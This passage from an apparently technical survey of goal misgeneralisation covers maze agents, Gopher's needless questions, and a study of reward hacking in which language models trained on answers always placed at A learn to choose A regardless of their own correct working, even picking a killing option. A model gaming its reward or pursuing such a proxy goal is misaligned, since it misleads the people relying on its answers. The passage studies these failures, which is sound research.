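Suppose e is 5% and anti-experts appear in 1% of episodes (u = 1%). The probability that the guide is an anti-expert is then 17% after one penalty, 80% after two and 99% after three, so a sensible agent would soon stop following. If u is zero, the probability stays at zero however many penalties the agent receives. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest that their kind of training produces a network that makes roughly this inference, based on the situations it met in training. If so, it was reasonable for the agent to keep following, because no guide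 in its experience had ever been wrong.

The same training method can produce agents that learn from penalties. In a small, empty world with four spheres, Bhoopchand and colleagues saw an agent learn first to follow the bot, then to remember the order, and finally to work out the order itself by trying spheres and using the rewards. It became more efficient than the bot, which always passed through the centre of each sphere although touching it was enough.

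For their main agent, the researchers deliberately prevented this last stage, because they wanted to study learning from others. They measured how much the agent gained from the expert with

CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E.

E is the expert's score. The other terms are the agent's scores when the expert is present throughout (A_full), absent (A_solo), or present for the first half of the episode (A_half). An agent that does equally well alone has a CT of 0, a pure follower gets about 0.75, and one that follows and remembers perfectly gets about 1. The training program widened the range of tasks when CT rose above 0.85 and narrowed it when CT fell below 0.75. This kept the tasks hard enough that copying brought more reward than experimenting.

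Removing the guide did not work either. Agents that trained alone with five spheres learned to avoid them. This may be because, under the scoring rules, choosing spheres at random loses about 0.2 points per visit in the long run, so an agent that has not yet discovered the cyclic order scores higher by staying away.

### Mixing reliable and unreliable guides

As a remedy, Bhoopchand and colleagues propose training with a variety of guides, including noisy experts and experts whose objectives differ from the agent's. They hypothesize that the agent would then learn which guides to copy and when to explore alone.

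By the scores above, a policy that always follows earns 32 points less in an episode with an anti-expert than one that uses the correct cycle after three penalties. If 1% of training episodes had an anti-expert, the incentive to learn the second policy would average 0.32 points per episode, or 1.6% of the expert's 20. At 10%, it would be 16%. In the maze experiments, the share of distinguishing levels required ranged from about 1% to 10%, so the right share of anti-expert episodes for this task would have to be found by experiment.

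The mix must include both honest guides and anti-experts. If every guide were an anti-expert, the agent could learn to avoid each demonstrated pair of spheres, and it would then fail with an honest guide.

A guide's reliability must also vary independently of anything the agent can see. If the unreliable bots in training were always slow, the agent could learn to distrust slow bots and ignore penalties. The designers would have replaced one correlation with another, and a fast anti-expert would mislead the agent. When speed and reliability vary separately, the agent has to use rewards to judge which bots are reliable.

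*Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024) used a milder kind of unreliability. Agents trained alongside an expert whose actions included an adjustable amount of random noise, so that they would learn that others can be wrong and would copy selectively. Each episode consisted of several trials, and the chance of seeing the expert fell from 100% in the first trial to 0% in the last.

With moderate noise, though, a guide is still right most of the time, so an agent does better to follow it and overlook its occasional errors. The agent that followed the anti-expert could already do this without practice, since it coped with noise of up to 30%. An agent trained only with noisy experts might therefore still trust a guide that is always wrong. To learn when to abandon a guide completely, it would need some training episodes in which following the guide earns less reward than exploring alone.

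## Goal generalisation across many sequences of training tasks

Nearly all the agents described so far trained on one mix of situations throughout. Many practical systems train in stages, first on one task and then on another, so a goal from an early stage might still influence behaviour after the reward has changed. Brown and Young, whose agents in the coloured mazes tended to follow shape, studied this across many training sequences. They trained 298 agents on one or two tasks each, gave every agent the same 276 tests, and tried to predict the agents' choices from the training sequence alone.

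### One goal, then another

Each maze is an 8-by-8 grid in which every square has a 20% chance of being a wall. Brown and Young discarded mazes with unreachable squares, so the agent could always reach the goal. The agent and the object start in random empty squares, so no fixed place can serve as a proxy. The agent is a convolutional network trained with PPO, and its input is an image of the whole maze.

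In training, the goal is a black, red or blue cross, plus sign, diamond or ring, which makes 12 possible goals. The agent trains on one goal in a one-stage sequence, and in a two-stage sequence the same network then continues training on another. Some sequences add a distractor, a second object that earns no reward. The agents' reward often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly. In some sequences it did not drop, because the agent already went to objects that shared a feature with the new goal.

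The tests add green objects, circles and hollow diamonds, none of which occur in training. Four colours and six shapes make 24 objects, which form 276 pairs. Each test places one pair in a maze and records which object the agent reaches, if either.

### What the 276 pairs test

The table sorts the pairs for an agent that trained only on a red cross.

| Objects in the test | Pairs | What the choice shows |
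|---|---|---|
| Red cross, and an object that is neither red nor a cross | 15 | whether the agent still reaches its goal |
| Red cross, and an object that is red or a cross | 8 | whether a partial match distracts it |
| Red object of another shape, and a cross of another colour | 15 | colour against shape |
| Object with one of the two features, and an object with neither | 120 | whether one feature is enough |
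| Two red objects that aren't crosses, or two crosses that aren't red | 13 | the influence of the other feature |
| Two objects that are neither red nor crosses | 105 | what attracts the agent when nothing matches |

The goals "go to red things", "go to crosses" and "go to red crosses" all lead to the same object only in the 15 pairs of the top row. Colour and shape are still linked in those pairs, so those tests cannot distinguish the three goals.

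All 276 pairs involve extrapolation for this agent, because the red cross is the only object whose colour and shape are both familiar. The number of objects is also new, since the agent trained with one object in the maze and now has two. Interpolation is impossible because colour and shape are both unordered here.

Agents with more varied training can be tested on new combinations of familiar colours and shapes, but such tests are rare. In the earlier example, with a red cross as the goal and a blue ring as the distractor, only 6 of the 276 pairs use just familiar colours and shapes. One is the training pair in a new maze, one contains two new combinations, and four contain a familiar object and a new combination. Averages over all the tests therefore mostly measure extrapolation.

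They also don't measure how often agents pursued the wrong goal. Only 23 of the pairs include the red cross, and in the others the agent would get no training reward no matter what it did. In those pairs, as with the yellow gem, someone would have to decide what the designers wanted before calling a choice a mistake.

### Scoring an agent's preferences

To summarise an agent's choices, Brown and Young used Elo scores, which chess players use to compare strength. Each object gets a score V, and the probability that the agent chooses object A over object B is

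1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

An object that leads another by 200 points has a 76% chance of being chosen over it, and a lead of 400 points raises the chance to 91%. Reaching neither object counts as a third option with a score of zero, so the agent usually leaves objects with negative scores alone. Most objects had negative scores. Agents trained on more features pursued more objects.

The scores describe the agents well. When Brown and Young fitted them to three quarters of an agent's tests, the scores predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the remaining tests, excluding near-ties. But a low score can mean either that an object doesn't attract the agent or that the agent can't navigate to it in an unfamiliar scene. Agents also reach some objects by accident. For example, Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents stepped on an invisible object on their way to a visible one.

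To measure the pull of a single feature, Brown and Young averaged the scores of the objects that have it.

### Goals that outlast their reward

One agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross. After the second stage it was attracted to crosses, but it kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. An agent that trained only on the red cross did not have these preferences.

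To check that this was a general effect, Brown and Young compared sequences that differed only in one feature of the first goal, such as having a red or black diamond instead of the blue one. Across the two-stage sequences without distractors, a feature that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher at the end than it did when a different feature replaced it.

The reward in the second stage did not penalise the agent for keeping its old goal. In a maze that contains only a red cross, an agent with the goal "go to red crosses" earns the same reward as one with the goal "go to red crosses and blue diamonds". Every maze in that stage is therefore non-distinguishing for the two goals, however long the stage lasts. Adding blue diamonds that gave no reward would have made some of the mazes distinguishing, because a detour to a diamond would delay the reward.

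Networks can quickly lose learned behaviour when later training opposes it. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), networks that did not replay earlier experience almost completely lost their earlier behaviour within five encounters with each situation.

A different effect appeared when the two goals shared a feature. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross developed a stronger preference for red, but it valued crosses much less than an agent that had trained only on the red cross. The agent that had trained on both could already reach the new goal by heading for something red, so it had less to gain from learning the shape. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". A rat that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

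The order of the stages matters when the goals have a feature in common. Brown and Young found that agents often valued the cross shape much less if it was part of the second goal than if it was part of the first. When the goals had no feature in common, they found no strong effect of order.

### Imitating training with ten numbers

The objects in the maze determine whether a test separates two goals. Which object the agent chooses depends on its training, and Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients to predict that choice. The method replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them.

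An object's value v is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. If the object is alone in the maze, the model gives the agent a probability

p = e^v / (1 + e^v)

of reaching it. Training then increases

p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The function h is the entropy of the choice, which is largest when p is one half, so this term stops p from rising to 1. Without a distractor, the sum is largest when v = 1/τ. Brown and Young's fitted τ is 0.698, so training stops when the goal's value is about 1.43 and the probability of reaching it is about 81%.

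How this increase is divided between features depends on a table K. The diagonal entry K_jj describes how readily agents come to value feature j, and K_ij describes how training on feature i affects the value of feature j. If the goal has colour c and shape s, a full stage of training changes the value of feature j by

(1/τ − v) × (K_jc + K_js) / (K_cc + K_ss + 2K_cs),

where v is the goal's value before the stage. The next stage begins with the values that the previous one left behind.

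Among the trained features, the diagonal entries are highest for the cross (8.9), the ring and the plus sign (both 6.1), followed by blue (4.8), red (4.5), the diamond (3.5) and black (1.6). This order matches the agents' preferences in the coloured mazes. The shape accounts for about two thirds of the increase in value on a red cross, but only 44% on a red diamond.

The other entries show that training on one feature can change the value of another. Training on a diamond raises the value of circles, even though no agent trained on a circle. Training on a ring lowers the value of crosses. Filled diamonds and circles probably look similar at 16 by 16 pixels. Colours and shapes have no natural order, but for the network some unfamiliar shapes are closer to the trained ones than others. The survey puts all extrapolation on an unordered factor in one category, so it does not capture this difference.

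### From a red diamond and a red cross to a test

The next table applies these formulas to five training sequences, using the fitted parameters and assuming that each stage runs until the values stop changing. The results are predictions of the model, not measurements of agents.

| Training sequence | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | −0.19 | −1.05 | 1.63 | −0.75 |
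| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.15 | −1.07 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.13 | −1.12 | 1.30 | 0.30 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | −0.12 | 0.66 | 1.55 | 0.51 |
| Red cross, then blue diamond | −0.24 | 0.81 | 1.29 | 0.63 |

In one sequence, the agent is trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross. Before any training, the value of the red diamond is −1.76. It has to rise by 3.19 to reach 1.43, and red receives more than half of this increase. The red cross therefore starts the second stage with a value of −0.04. Its value needs to rise by only 1.47, compared with 2.82 for an untrained agent, so the cross shape gains much less.

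Suppose the test offers a blue cross and a red ring. With two objects, the model's probabilities are proportional to e^v for each object and to 1 for reaching neither. An agent trained only on the red cross should choose the blue cross in 58% of episodes and the red ring in 9%. An agent trained first on the red diamond and then on the red cross should choose the blue cross in 20% and the red ring in 37%. The model therefore predicts opposite preferences for two agents that both finished training on the red cross.

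The table also reproduces the effect of order. When both goals are red, the cross has a value of 1.30 if it comes first and 0.28 if it comes second. When the goals share no feature, order makes much less difference. When a blue diamond is followed by a red cross, blue keeps a value of 0.66, which matches the persistence that Brown and Young observed.

### How accurate the predictions are

Brown and Young fitted the model's 57 parameters to the choices of all the agents together. They measured its error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted and observed probabilities agree. For comparison, they tried versions that used only the last stage or ignored the order of the stages. They also fitted scores directly to each agent's choices, which shows how low the error could go.

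| Method | Error on all agents | Error on held-out sequences | Fitted to one-stage agents, error on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chance of each outcome | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| All stages, order ignored | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Feature scores fitted to each agent | 0.125 | – | – |
| Object scores fitted to each agent | 0.092 | – | – |

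The full model closes about 79% of the gap between an even guess and the best object scores. It correctly predicts the preferred object in 87.7% of tests, again excluding near-ties. Accuracy falls to 79.0% without the episodes in which the agent reached neither object, so part of the model's success comes from predicting whether an agent would reach either object.

Using only the last stage reduces the figure from 87.7% to 77.3%, so the earlier stage matters. Ignoring the order reduces it only to 87.1%. This seems surprising given the strong order effects above, since 5 of the 11 possible second goals share a feature with the first. Brown and Young conclude that order accounts for a small part of the overall variation in preferences, but say their model may not fully capture its effects.

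The low error on held-out sequences comes from a relatively easy test. These sequences consist of familiar goals, and the model has already been fitted to other agents trained on those goals, so the test is mostly of new combinations of training stages. Predicting two-stage agents from one-stage agents is harder because it requires extrapolating to more stages. The error then rises to 0.185, which is still about half that of an even guess.

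The model could not predict how agents would respond to a purple star. It has parameters for green objects and circles only because Brown and Young had already tested agents on them. A designer would have to observe how some trained agents respond to a new kind of object before using the method on it.

### One seed for each agent

Brown and Young argue that their many similar sequences partly make up for having only one seed per agent, because each feature appears in many agents. This argument works for averages, such as the persistence of first-stage features, but is weaker for the examples of individual agents, where the effect of an unusual seed could be mistaken for an effect of the training sequence.

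For example, one of the 100 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a red line on a black background also capably pursued a blue line when the alternative was a green one. A researcher who had trained only that agent might have concluded that training on red lines teaches agents to prefer blue.

Using only one seed per sequence also makes the model's remaining error hard to interpret. Some of it may come from chance differences between training runs, which no method could predict from the sequence of goals. Running several seeds per sequence would show how much of the error comes from chance.

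Researchers can still learn things from a population of agents that they cannot learn from one. Langosco and colleagues found an agent that chose a yellow gem over a red line, which showed that colour can outweigh shape. Brown and Young varied the goals one feature at a time and showed that whether colour outweighs shape depends on the shape, and that an earlier stage of training can change the preference. With one agent or one sequence, the same preference might have looked like a fixed property of the network.

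All of these agents used the same algorithm and the same kind of network, and none trained on more than two goals. A different algorithm or network might favour other features. Brown and Young also cite work suggesting that much longer training could make early goals and easily learned features less important.

The goals were simple objects in full view, and the model treats an object's value as the sum of its colour's value and its shape's value. An agent that wanted red crosses but had no interest in other red things or other crosses would not fit this model. The lower error of the object scores, 0.092 against 0.125 for the feature scores, suggests that some agents preferred particular combinations. Keys would be harder still to describe this way, because their value depends on how many chests are left to open, which a fixed score for "key" could not represent.

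## Language models: the number of unknowns and the position of the answer

Brown and Young generated every maze that their agents trained on. A language model, by contrast, has already learned to predict text from an enormous collection of documents before an experiment begins. This stage is called pretraining, and researchers rarely know exactly what the collection contained. They can still control the examples or rewards that they add afterwards. Two experiments did this with factors simple enough to state exactly: the number of unknown variables in an expression and the position of the correct answer in a list.

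### Asking for a number that is already there

In 2022, Shah and colleagues tested Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. Their prompt described a computer system that evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3. The system asks the user for the value of each unknown and gives the answer once it has them all. Ten example dialogues followed, each with two unknowns, so the system always asked two questions before it answered.

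Gopher then played the computer in a new dialogue with zero to three unknowns. For each number of unknowns, the researchers generated 100 prompts at random and measured how likely Gopher was to continue with a question or with an answer.

This experiment used prompting, not reinforcement learning, so Gopher received no reward and its parameters did not change. The ten examples in its input took the place of training. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization still applies, because it does not depend on reinforcement learning.

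Gopher asked the right questions when there were one or three unknowns, but it also asked a question when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 after the user replied with 6. Shah and colleagues describe its goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

| Unknowns in the test | Distance from the examples | Questions needed | Questions if the model always asks at least one | Gopher's behaviour |
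|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | asked a needless question |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | asked for the unknown |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | asked for both |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | asked for all three |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | not tested |

The number of unknowns is an ordered factor with a single value in the examples, so zero, one and three are all extrapolation. With n unknowns, the task requires n questions and the proxy requires max(1, n). These differ only when n is zero, where the task requires no questions and the proxy requires one. The delivery robot's basket also has a threshold past which goal and proxy disagree, but here the threshold is at the bottom of the scale.

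Zero is also further from two than one or three is, so the pattern of successes and failures alone does not rule out distance as the cause. A test with four unknowns would help, because four is as far from two as zero is and the proxy still agrees with the task at four. But the form of the error already suggests that the proxy is the cause. An expression without unknowns is the easiest kind, and Gopher could evaluate it, as it did right after its needless question. Its arithmetic was not perfect (in one dialogue it gave −4 for 6 + u when u was −4), but poor arithmetic would not explain why it asked what 6 is.

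The prompt also stated the intended goal. It mentioned expressions with "zero or more unknown variables" and told the computer to give the value when it knew all the variables. Unlike a CoinRun agent, which learns only from rewards, Gopher had an instruction that covered the test case, but the ten examples outweighed it. The result comes from one prompt format and a 2022 model, so it doesn't show how often newer models make this mistake.

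### A correct answer that is always A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, used reinforcement learning. They turned school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection into 1,266 multiple-choice training questions. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, wrote three wrong options for each problem, based on common mistakes in the working.

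The researchers made two versions of the training set with the same questions and options. In the unbiased version, the correct answer could be at A, B, C or D. In the biased version, it was always at A. The test consisted of 135 new questions with the correct answer in a random position.

They trained ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using up to three random seeds for each version. The training method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each question and makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The models earned reward for choosing the correct option and for using the required format, regardless of the quality of their reasoning.

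Each option has a position and is either right or wrong. In the biased training set, A was always right and the other three were always wrong. A test question with its right answer at C has a right option at C and a wrong one at A, which are both new combinations of values that occurred in training. If we instead treat the position of the right answer as the factor, it had only one value in training, and the test is extrapolation on an unordered factor. The same ambiguity arose with the coin in CoinRun, which Mishra and colleagues mention as a close parallel.

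About three quarters of the test questions are distinguishing on either description. A model that always chooses A gets all of these wrong and the rest right.

Many of the models did almost exactly this. After unbiased training, Qwen2.5 1.5B (1.5 billion parameters) answered about 67% of the test questions correctly and chose A about 33% of the time. After biased training, it answered about 26% correctly and chose A about 99% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, while its rate of choosing A rose from 26% to 94%. The larger Qwen2.5 models kept their high accuracy and seldom defaulted to A.

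In biased training, the reward favoured the proxy, choosing A, for any model that was imperfect at the goal, solving the problem. Mishra and colleagues say the two earn identical reward, but that is true only of a model that never makes a mistake. Based on its accuracy after unbiased training, Qwen2.5 1.5B could expect a correctness reward of about 0.67 per question by solving problems and 1 by choosing A. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures are 0.82 and 1. No training question was distinguishing in the sense of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, but their definition concerns optimal policies.

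The first stage of training probably widened this gap, because the models had to reply with a single letter and didn't write out their reasoning until the last stage. A small model that can't write out its reasoning will often get a problem wrong, but it can always answer A. The difference in reward may also help explain why larger Qwen models resisted the shortcut, since it would have increased their reward less. It can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B solved most problems and still ended up choosing A.

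### Right working, wrong letter

Low accuracy could also mean that biased training had damaged the models' ability to do arithmetic. Reading their written reasoning is one way to check, because a model may work out the right number and then choose an option that contradicts it.

Mishra and colleagues give an example from Qwen2.5 3B. One juice box costs 4 dollars, a second costs 5 dollars more than the first, and a third costs 7 dollars more than the first. The question is how much more the third costs than the second. The model correctly calculated prices of 9 and 11 dollars and a difference of 2, but chose option A, which was 3, instead of option D, which was 2.

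They counted such cases, which they call reasoning-answer decoupling, in two ways. A numeric check compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer. Separately, GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the reasoning supported the correct solution. Both counts included a case only if the chosen option was wrong. "Recovered" in the table means models that had biased training followed by 200 steps of unbiased training.

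| Model | Numeric check: unbiased / biased / recovered | Judge: unbiased / biased / recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.2% / 28.6% / 17.8% | 11.4% / 42.7% / 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.0% / 19.3% / 0.0% | 5.7% / 65.9% / 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.2% / 1.7% / 0.0% | 2.5% / 5.4% / 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% / 15.6% / 1.2% | 2.2% / 29.1% / 11.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.7% / 9.9% / 5.4% | 31.1% / 26.9% / 28.6% |

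A model that always chose A would be wrong on about 75% of the questions. By the judge's count, then, Qwen2.5 3B reasoned correctly in most of the cases where it chose the wrong letter, while the numeric check puts the share at about a quarter. The numeric check may miss correct reasoning that ends with a different number. The judge may overcount, since it reported decoupling in 31% of answers from the smallest Gemma model even after unbiased training, which did not favor A.

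Both measures rise sharply for Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, so these models kept at least part of their ability but did not use it when choosing an option. That fits goal misgeneralization better than capability failure. For Gemma 3 1B, the measures barely differ between biased and unbiased training, and they do not show which failure occurred.

### Choosing A outside mathematics

The preference for A also spread to other questions. Mishra and colleagues gave the models 50 questions on biology, chemistry, computer science, logic and management from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. After biased training, Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A for 72–80% of them, compared with 24–32% after unbiased training. In one run, Qwen2.5 3B chose A 82% of the time, up from 34%. Because there were so few questions, the researchers treat these figures only as a sign of the effect's direction.

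They also asked the models to choose between two careers, killing people for money or honest work, and sampled 50 replies per model. When killing was option A, the biased version of Qwen2.5 1.5B chose it in 84% of replies, compared with 4% for the original model. When they swapped the options, the biased model never chose killing, which shows that it was choosing by position and had not acquired a preference for violence. After biased training, most of the larger models still chose killing at a rate near zero. This is only one prompt, so it shows that the habit can carry over to a question far from arithmetic, but not how often that happens.

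The 200 steps of unbiased training removed the habit of choosing A from some models but not others. Two runs of Qwen2.5 1.5B still chose A for about 84% of the MMLU questions, and the same model chose the killing option in 70% of replies when it was listed as A. In Brown and Young's mazes, an old goal could survive because the second stage of training never penalised it. Here the unbiased training did penalise choosing A, but only on mathematics questions. A model could therefore learn to ignore position in mathematics, earn full reward, and still prefer A everywhere else.

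### Language against content, and sentence pattern against subject

*measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a write-up of experiments run partly with automated research tools from Redwood Research, describes a cleaner test of new combinations. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to sort passages into two categories. In one training set, the first category was always computer code with Spanish text and the second was always English prose. The test used Spanish prose and English code, so only the pairings were new, and the model sorted these passages by language.

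The experiment covered 37 features of text, including language, tone and whether a passage contained false claims. The researchers linked the features in pairs and ran 1,326 contests between them. They gave each feature a strength, similar to the Elo scores for objects in the mazes. When they estimated the strengths with one pair left out, the stronger feature won the omitted contest in 92.4% of cases. Language was among the strongest features, while lying and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) were among the weakest.

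A single strength score per feature does not fully explain which feature the model learns to sort by. When confident passages were always happy and hedged passages always sad, the model learned to sort by mood. When the researchers reversed the pairing, it learned to sort by confidence. Instructions also had an effect. When the training prompt named the feature to sort by, the model usually shifted towards using that feature.

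These models learned from labels instead of rewards and classified text instead of acting on a goal. The researcher who wrote up the work also thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but puts the chance that the overall account is right at about 80%.

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia, giving each type of fact, such as the country of a place or the genre of a work, its own sequence of parts of speech. When they tested the models on facts of one type written in the sequence of another, accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.51 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.94 to 0.40 for the 13-billion-parameter model, so the larger model was no more robust.

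The models had come to rely on the pattern. When the researchers kept the pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, so that the sentence no longer expressed the fact, the 7-billion-parameter version still gave the original answer 90% of the time. But a fall in accuracy does not show what the models were doing instead. Attributing a proxy to them would also require checking, for instance, whether they named a genre when a question about a country used the pattern for genres.

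### An unknown training range

The categories assigned to these tests are relative to the examples that the researchers supplied. They would probably be different relative to everything the models had processed. Gopher almost certainly saw sums like 6 + 2 in pretraining, and any model trained on a large part of the web has seen multiple-choice questions with the correct answer at C. A test can therefore require extrapolation from ten examples in a prompt and still be similar to what the model saw in pretraining.

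A report of such a test should therefore name the stage of training it is relative to. Familiarity from an earlier stage may offer little protection. Qwen2.5 1.5B, for example, chose A for 99% of the mathematics questions. Pretraining had rewarded it for predicting text, not for choosing correct answers. Earlier training could sometimes help, for example by making a skill easier to recover, but that is hard to measure without knowing what the earlier training contained.

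Shaib and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested models trained by other organisations. They often could not obtain the exact distribution of sentence patterns in the training data, so they approximated it from a model's performance on the original patterns. This is practical, but the reasoning becomes circular if someone then uses the estimated training range to explain the model's performance.

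The rewards may be as uncertain as the contexts. InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues could not decide whether this was goal misgeneralization, because the raters had been told to put helpfulness first and might have preferred the harmful answer. If they did, the model was pursuing the goal its training had rewarded.

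Mishra and colleagues avoided much of the difficulty by training a second copy of each model on the unbiased questions. Both copies had the same pretraining and saw the same questions and options, but the answers were in different positions. The researchers could therefore attribute the difference in behaviour to the link between correctness and position, without knowing whether the test was new to the model as a whole.

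That comparison requires someone to have noticed the link. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found that post-training datasets contain many accidental correlations, for example between a question's format and its content. Developers often don't notice these correlations, but models learn them and may then reject a true statement because of the format of the question. Murray and colleagues found unintended behaviour of this kind in models from several leading companies.

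Other links depend on conditions that never change during training, so nobody would think to list them as factors. In a hypothetical example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant learns before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a user's meetings with friends. She always likes to meet in restaurants, so "book a restaurant" and "arrange what she prefers" lead to the same bookings. When the pandemic starts, she wants video calls, but the assistant keeps booking tables. Her friends, the restaurants and the wording of her requests could all match the training data, and a developer who checked each of them would classify the new requests as in-distribution.
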